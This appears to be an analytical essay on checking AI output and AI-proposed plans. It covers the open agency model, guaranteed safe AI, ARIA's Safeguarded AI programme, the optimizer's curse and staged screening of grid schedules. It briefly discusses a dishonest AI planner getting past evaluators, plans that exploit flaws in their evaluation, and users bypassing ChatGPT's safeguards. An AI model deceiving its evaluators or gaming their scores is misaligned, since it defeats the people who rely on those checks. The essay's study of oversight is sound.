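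The premise that unchecked output isn't worth using is therefore too broad. A company could test it by randomly choosing some low-risk changes to skip review and reviewing the others as usual. If the unreviewed changes led to better results after a year, counting the cost of the reviews and all the harm to the company and its customers, the premise would be false for that kind of change. The flat revert rate at the company described earlier doesn't show whether it is.

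### Why firms might use unchecked output anyway

An unsafe product can still be worth using for the people who profit from it when they don't bear all the risk. Catalini and colleagues expect this to happen often.

Suppose a firm can spend $100,000 on a check that removes a 1 percent chance of a $20 million accident. The check prevents $200,000 of harm on average, so it is worth doing. But if the firm would pay only a quarter of the cost of an accident, the check saves it just $50,000 on average, and the firm makes more money by skipping it. Competition strengthens this incentive when buyers can't tell checked products from unchecked ones, because a careful firm then has higher costs and can't charge more.

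Catalini and colleagues call the harmful part of this unchecked work a "Trojan Horse" externality (a cost that falls on others). In their model, its size is the amount of AI labor multiplied by the share that nobody reliably checks and by how far the AI has drifted from what people want. The worst case is a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output is very high but much of it is useless or dangerous.

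If they are right, the shortage of checkers would limit how much AI output benefits people, but not how much of it firms use. Stricter liability could change that. In the example above, the firm would gain from the check if it had to pay more than half the cost of an accident.

Some evidence suggests that organizations skip checks under pressure. For example, the software company that doubled its output let a larger share of changes through without human review. But many of the resulting faults would harm the company itself, so this is weak evidence that firms are shifting risk onto others. Catalini and colleagues also cite reports of "secret cyborgs", employees who use AI without telling their managers. This fits the theory better, because the employees get credit for the extra work while their employers bear much of the risk.

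The historical examples are less convincing. One is Zillow, an American property company that relied on a pricing model to buy houses and overpaid for many of them before it stopped in 2021. The case shows how errors can build up while a company waits for results, but Zillow already had a strong reason to check the prices, because it and its shareholders bore much of the loss.

Other evidence suggests that firms often do check. The firms in Chen and Stratton's study spent more time on reviews after adopting agents, although this slowed them down. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has spread slowly in some fields largely because of safety concerns. Firms may be more careful where regulators are watching or where a failure would clearly be their fault.

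A change in the law would provide a better test. If a country made firms pay for more of the harm their AI products caused, the theory predicts that firms there would check more and their customers would suffer fewer failures than customers of similar firms elsewhere. If firms did not check more after the change, shared risk would not explain why they skip checks.

### Organizations as the limit

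Even if all three premises were true, something other than checking could limit AI's effects more. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of this transformation will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what AI can do.

Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as an example. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and the risks to patients. More expert reviewers would not remove this checking bottleneck. Kapoor and colleagues criticize people who end their analysis there, and ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and whether regulators could work differently. On this view, checking capacity depends partly on rules that people can change.

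In other cases, more checking would make little difference. Kapoor and colleagues note that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. A company may likewise have a well-tested program that it can't use until it has retrained its staff and rewritten its contracts.

Sometimes production is still the limit. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a method for training AI models that would match a recent human invention the agents had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The results were easy to score, so extra checkers would not have helped. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. This means that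 AI is not yet producing large amounts of some of the work that is hardest to check.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. It credited the unusually good results of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment in the organization. Yet in November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building new AI systems a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI could have been a major factor without speeding up overall progress if other sources of progress had slowed. Neither statement shows whether checking, computing power or something else was limiting the laboratory's progress.

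A company could test more directly whether checking limits its output by giving extra reviewers to some randomly chosen teams. If those teams then released more useful software than the others, checking had been limiting them. If their review queues got shorter but they released no more than before, the company should look for the bottleneck elsewhere, perhaps in its monthly release schedule or in how quickly customers can adopt new software.

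## Checking plans that AI systems propose

AI systems can propose plans as well as designs for chips and software. A plan might set out when an electricity company should repair each of its lines, or how a city should reduce traffic. Checking a plan means deciding whether it would achieve what people want without unacceptable harm.

### How a plan differs from a design

Suppose an AI system proposes that a city close six central streets to cars. The city's specification requires that the average journey get shorter and that ambulances reach every address within eight minutes. It leaves out the shops on those streets that need deliveries and the children who cross the road that will carry the diverted traffic. A chip's specification can have gaps too, but a chip affects the rest of a product only through a fixed set of connections. A street closure can affect almost anything in the city, and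 nobody could list everything that residents want left alone.

The checker also has to predict a plan's effects. A correct multiplier gives the right product in any country and any year, but the effect of closing a street depends on the weather, fuel prices and how drivers respond. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million test miles without trouble. The result is good evidence of safety only while other drivers behave as they did during the test. If they get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, the car may be less safe than the test suggested.

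A chip company that misses a bug can usually pay to manufacture a corrected version, and a city can reopen streets it has closed, but a plan to evacuate a city before a flood might get only one chance. A single outcome is also weak evidence of how good a plan was. A plan with a 10 percent chance of disaster succeeds nine times out of ten, so people who carry it out once will probably conclude that it was sound.

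### The open agency model

People often imagine advanced AI as a single agent that forms its own plans and carries them out. Eric Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, proposes dividing the work instead, roughly as follows:

1. People describe a goal and its limits, such as a budget. Several AI models each propose plans, most of which nobody will use.
2. Other AI systems, as different from one another as possible, criticize and compare the plans.
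3. People choose a plan with the help of these evaluations.
4. Separate systems carry it out as a series of bounded tasks, each with its own schedule and budget.
5. Further systems monitor the results, and people revise the plan.

A simple version already exists in travel planning, where an AI system suggests itineraries, the traveler picks one, and making the reservations is the bounded task. Drexler thinks the same pattern could work for building a factory or developing a drug. People already divide such projects among planners, managers, specialists and auditors, and he sees no real gain in merging those jobs into one opaque system.

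The model divides work by role rather than by ability, so copies of the same very capable AI system could fill every role, provided that each did only its own job. Drexler's follow-up, *Role Architectures* (2023), argues that this makes safety easier to achieve, because a system needs to behave acceptably only in its particular role, not in every possible situation.

This solves the part of the checking problem that comes from hidden plans and unlimited authority. The system that produces a plan doesn't carry it out. The systems that do need a written description of the plan, so people can read it before anyone acts and reject a plan that its producer explains badly. Bounded tasks also let people stop after each one. The city could close one street for a month before it closed the other five.

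The open agency model doesn't make the evaluations correct. Three evaluators could approve the street closures because none of them thought of the children crossing the road. Stopping after each task doesn't help if the harm appears years later or one of the tasks can't be undone. The model also adds more checking, because every extra proposal needs an evaluation.

Drexler's readers disagreed about how much of the checking people would do. One worried that human decisions would make the arrangement too slow. Another expected AI systems to do most of the evaluating, since a complicated plan might contain terabytes of instructions that nobody could read. This reader estimated that running so many systems would take 10 to 20 times as much computing hardware, which a company might accept when a failure could bankrupt it.

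### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want stronger evidence than an evaluator's opinion. Their approach, "guaranteed safe AI", has three components. Suppose an AI system proposes how much water to release from a dam each day.

- The world model is a mathematical description of how rain, releases and the river's level affect one another, including what engineers don't know about them.
- The safety specification sets the acceptable effects. For example, the chance that the river overflows the town's flood wall this year must be below one in 10,000.
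- The verifier is a program that establishes whether the plan meets the specification according to the world model, and supplies evidence that others can check.

The evidence can vary in strength. The strongest kind is a proof that the river stays below the wall in every case the model allows. A proven upper limit on the probability of an overflow is weaker. An estimate that would approach a correct limit if the computer ran long enough is weaker still, because it could be wrong whenever the computer stops.

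Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide this kind of assurance. OpenAI spent months testing ChatGPT, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. The researchers compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade after engineers came to understand the theory better.

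*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defense of the approach, explains that the world model can be inexact as long as the possibilities it allows include what really happens. Engineers can't predict next month's rainfall to the millimeter, but they may be confident that no more than 200 millimeters will fall in a day. If they are right, a release plan that is safe for every daily amount up to 200 millimeters will be safe for the rain that actually falls.

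The drawback of this method is its caution. If the engineers could rule out only rainfall above 2,000 millimeters a day, perhaps no plan would pass. The range of rainfall they consider has to be wide enough to include the actual amount but narrow enough for some useful plan to pass.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Dalrymple in 2026 for the podcast The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, described the basic worry as "passing off my uncertainty from one place to another". People who don't trust an AI system's plan would have to trust a model of the world instead.

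Dalrymple replied that good scientific theories are short, even when the best solution to a problem is too complicated for anyone to understand. Scientists could audit the theories while a program checked the proofs. Dalrymple also pointed out that a world model needs to support narrow conclusions, such as that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1 percent, rather than forecast the weather in 15 years.

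Critics doubt that this would work outside software. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers proved that its onboard software was free of certain bugs but proved nothing about the landing, which a single defective transistor could have ruined. Biology is harder still, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that one proposal would need something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

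Side effects are hard to rule out even when everything involved is software. A commenter on Dickson's essay imagines a program that sends harmless-looking requests to an online database and happens to trigger an unknown bug. To prove that this can't happen, the program's author would need a description of every system the program might reach. Checking a plan that affects a whole city would likewise require a complete description of the city, which nobody has.

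Defenders of the approach have several answers. One, recommended by Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who helped to develop it, is to design new systems to be easy to verify, much as programmers can avoid loops. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of AI self-verification are among the hardest problems in NP. Designing for easy verification also limits the force of this argument.

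Another answer is to prove something narrower. Dalrymple suggests that engineers might prove that an automated factory can make only protective masks, rather than try to prove that a genetic sequence is harmless.

Engineers can also watch for signs that the model is wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was hard to model, so the developers approximated it with three imaginary springs. They had no proof of how accurate the approximation was, but a monitoring program could compare the ball's real movements with the predicted ones and switch to a simpler controller if the two differed too much.

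With a reliable backup, the verifier has less to prove. If an AI system runs a dam, the verifier only needs to show, every few minutes, that a simple backup controller could still bring the water back to a safe level if it took over, rather than that the AI will run the dam safely all year. This works only if the backup can still recover from what the AI has done, so it would not help with a single decision that nobody can reverse.

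The guarantee in Guaranteed Safe AI depends on a world model, and monitoring is a way to find out whether that model still fits. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objected that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. Although monitoring is still useful, the objection does show that "guaranteed safe" is a misleading name for a system that is safe only if its model is right.

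The approach does not yet include a good way to handle plans whose effects depend on how people react. Another commenter on the same essay asked how anyone could build a model that reliably includes every way a person might respond to an AI system's messages. The commenter also asked how much of the economy the proposal would cover if it really meant using powerful AI only for tasks with a single provably correct answer.

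If a task has only one acceptable answer, an AI system can't hide anything harmful in its answer. To get a unique design for a mask, for example, engineers might specify its cost, weight and efficiency, then add about 50 tiebreakers, such as having the smoothest possible shape. In a 2026 interview, Dalrymple estimated that such tasks account for 5 to 12 percent of GDP. This is one person's rough guess, but even the higher figure would leave out most of the plans that people might want from AI.

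Agents might also learn better models from experience. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a simplified model as they act and measure how far it departs from what they observe. These measurements could reveal errors that would persist in a fixed model. But they may not show how accurate the model is when a plan creates conditions the agent hasn't encountered.

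### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has put £59 million into developing these ideas. Dalrymple directed its Safeguarded AI programme until 2026, when Nora Ammann took over. The programme's original aim was to let AI manage physical systems, such as power grids, under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would persuade countries to let powerful AI act only through "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs.

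The programme has since given up much of that plan. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that an international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. General-purpose AI has also improved faster than the programme expected, so ARIA canceled £18 million of work on specialized AI and moved the money to tools for writing and checking mathematical models. Dalrymple said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme would probably have chosen no team for that work anyway, because ordinary AI models would soon have the necessary skills.

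ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, including one to protect code that runs on millions of Android devices. Some earlier projects on physical systems are continuing. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and is building mathematical models of those chains.

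In the 2026 interview, Dalrymple said that the programme's work on world models was on schedule but still theoretical, with no tools to try. The programme ends in late 2027, and by then it will probably have produced much more evidence about proofs of software than about plans for acting in the physical world. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, people will have to concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions behind them.

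### Picking the best of many plans

When no proof is available, people have to rely on evaluators' scores, and an obvious policy is to generate many plans and choose the one with the highest score. The chosen plan will usually turn out worse than its score suggests. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this "the optimizer's curse" in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. It happens even if the evaluator is unbiased, meaning its errors average zero over all the plans, because a plan is more likely to get the highest score if the evaluator's error favors it.

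Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an error. The values and errors are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 such scores is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which is 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6.

Only half of that is real value. A score of 4.6 could come from a superb plan with no error or a mediocre plan with a huge one, but both are rarer than a good plan with a fairly large error. In general, the expected value of a plan with score s is:

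s × v² / (v² + e²)

Here v and e are the standard deviations of the true values and the errors, respectively. When v and e are equal, the expected value is s/2, so the winning plan is worth about 2.3 on average.

Adding candidates still helps in this model, but by less and less. Going from 100 plans to 1,000 raises the winner's average value from 1.8 to 2.3, and going to 10,000 raises it to 2.7. The operator could do better with only 1,000 plans by having four independent evaluators score each one and averaging their scores. The errors would be half as large, the winner would be worth 2.9 on average, and the process would take 4,000 evaluations instead of 10,000.

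More candidates can also do harm if a few plans exploit a flaw in the evaluation. Suppose one plan in 1,000 scores 10 because of such a flaw, although its true value is −5. Such a plan will be chosen whenever the pool contains one.

| Plans generated | Average value of the winner, with normal errors only | With one exploiting plan per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | −2.3 |
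| 10,000 | 2.7 | −5.0 |

With these invented figures, the best number of plans is between 40 and 50. Beyond that, the growing risk of including an exploiting plan outweighs the chance of finding a better honest one. In practice, nobody knows how common exploiting plans are, and an AI system that repeatedly revises its plans to raise their scores will tend to find them.

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each score for its uncertainty before choosing. This changes how much people should expect from the winner, but it can change which plan wins only if some evaluations are less reliable than others. Suppose a familiar plan scores 3 with an error standard deviation of 0.5, and a novel plan scores 4 with an error standard deviation of 1.5. By the formula above, their expected values are 2.4 and 1.2. Another precaution is to have the winner evaluated again by someone whose errors are independent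 of the first evaluator's. On average, the new score will be close to the plan's true value.

### Ten thousand maintenance schedules

A power grid gives a fuller example of how plans can pass through several checks. All the numbers in it are invented. An operator has to take each of its lines out of service for maintenance during the year without causing power cuts, and an AI system generates 10,000 possible schedules. Only 500 are sound. The rest have one serious fault each:

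- 6,100 break a written rule, for example by disconnecting both of the lines that supply a hospital.
- 2,500 would overload some piece of equipment.
- 800 rely on a wrong forecast, such as a mild January.
- 100 would fail because of how people react. For example, factories that agree to use less power during one repair might all catch up on production during the next.

A program first rejects every schedule that breaks a rule. A simulator then calculates the flow of power through the grid each day. It catches 96 percent of the overloads and misses the rest because it contains the wrong capacity for one old transformer. Finally, the operator reruns the simulations with demand and weather forecasts from a separate company, which exposes 95 percent of the schedules that relied on a wrong forecast. The simulations also reject some sound schedules. A person would need four hours to review each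 schedule that remains.

| Schedules | Generated | After rule checks | After simulation | After independent forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break a rule | 6,100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overload equipment | 2,500 | 2,500 | 100 | 100 |
| Rely on a wrong forecast | 800 | 800 | 800 | 40 |
| Fail because of people's reactions | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sound | 500 | 500 | 450 | 360 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 3,900 | 1,450 | 600 |
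| **Hours to review them all** | 40,000 | 15,600 | 5,800 | 2,400 |

The automatic checks remove more than 97 percent of the faulty schedules and 94 percent of the reviewing work. But 240 of the 600 remaining schedules are faulty, and the checks have caught none of the schedules that would fail because of how people react. The new forecasts didn't help with the transformer either, because the operator ran them through the same simulator.

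The operator has 80 hours of reviewers' time, enough to check 20 schedules. If it picks 20 of the 600 at random, about 12 will be sound and 8 will have a serious fault. Suppose reviewers approve every sound schedule and catch three-quarters of the faulty ones. They will approve about 14 schedules, of which 2, or 14 percent, are faulty. If they had reviewed 20 of the original 10,000 instead, about 83 percent of the schedules they approved would have been faulty.

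The operator might prefer to review the 20 schedules that look cheapest, but many of these could look cheap only because they put more load on the old transformer than it can carry. If 16 of the 20 are faulty, reviewers working just as long and as carefully as before approve four of those along with the four sound ones, and the chance of choosing a faulty schedule rises to 50 percent.

Reviewers can do more good by correcting the simulator than by rejecting schedules one at a time. Once they notice that the simulator has the wrong capacity for the transformer, an engineer can fix the figure and rerun the simulations, which removes all 100 schedules that overload the transformer. That leaves 500, of which 140 are faulty. With another 80 hours, the reviewers could check a new random 20, and about 9 percent of those they approved would be faulty. Most of the remaining faults would involve people's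 reactions, so the operator might gain more by calling the factories than by generating another 10,000 schedules.

The operator can also carry out the schedule one week at a time, as Drexler suggests. Suppose three-quarters of the faults first appear as a small problem that staff can correct by reconnecting a line. The chance of serious trouble then falls from 14 percent to less than 4 percent. This depends on the warnings coming early enough, and some faults might give no sign before the power goes out.

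### Which engineering methods work for plans

Most of the methods that engineers use to cope with too many designs also help with plans, but they depend on different conditions.

| Method | When it works for plans | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The important effects follow known rules, as with the flow of power through a grid | The world model leaves out something important |
| Comparison with a trusted version | The plan is a small change to one that has worked before | Conditions have changed since then |
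| Trial | People can test the plan on a small scale and undo it | The effects appear late, or only at full scale |
| Random sampling | There are many similar small plans, such as delivery routes | The plan is the only one of its kind |
| Staged screening | Each stage uses different information | Every stage shares the same error |
| Limiting intake | A few candidates are likely to include a good enough plan | Good plans are very rare |
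| Delegation to the producer | The producer can supply evidence that others can check | The evidence is a prediction about people |

Limiting intake does less harm with plans than with most designs. A software company that turns away half of its code changes loses the benefit of the good ones, but the grid operator needs only one schedule. It could ask for 1,000 schedules instead of 10,000 and still expect about 36 sound ones to pass the automatic checks.

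Trials are probably the best substitute for a proof when people's reactions matter, because they replace predictions with observations. They can still mislead, because drivers may put up with one closed street for a month but respond differently when all six close for good.

### Separate roles and the weak evaluator

Supporters of separate roles argue that people already manage projects that no single person could check. Investors in a factory can compare proposals, hire independent engineers and release money in stages without inspecting every bolt. A dishonest AI planner would likewise have to get past several evaluators and then the people monitoring each task. One of Drexler's readers adds that every attempt at deception leaves a record, so a planner that deceives people risks being replaced by another AI model.

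Skeptics answer that the plan people choose can only be as good as the evaluations they rely on. Another of Drexler's readers argues that a system made of mostly well-behaved parts can still drift from what people want, because each part has a reason to seek a larger budget. Dividing the roles doesn't make it easier to predict how a pension reform will turn out in fifty years. It may even make things worse if people trust a plan more because five similar AI systems have approved it.

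The supporters have the better case when a plan consists of small steps whose harm would appear quickly and be easy to repair. The evaluators can then make a fair number of mistakes, because monitoring will catch many of them. The skeptics have the better case when a plan is irreversible, slow to show results or aimed at changing how people behave, because almost all of the protection then comes from evaluating the plan before anyone acts.

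An organization can measure how weak its evaluators are by recording the score of each plan it carries out and comparing that score with the result. If the winning plans score 4.6 on average but turn out to be worth 2.3, it should expect future winners to be worth about half their scores, and spend more on evaluation before it asks for more plans. A grid operator could collect a useful record within a few years because it carries out repairs every week, but a government that reforms its pensions once in a generation could not.
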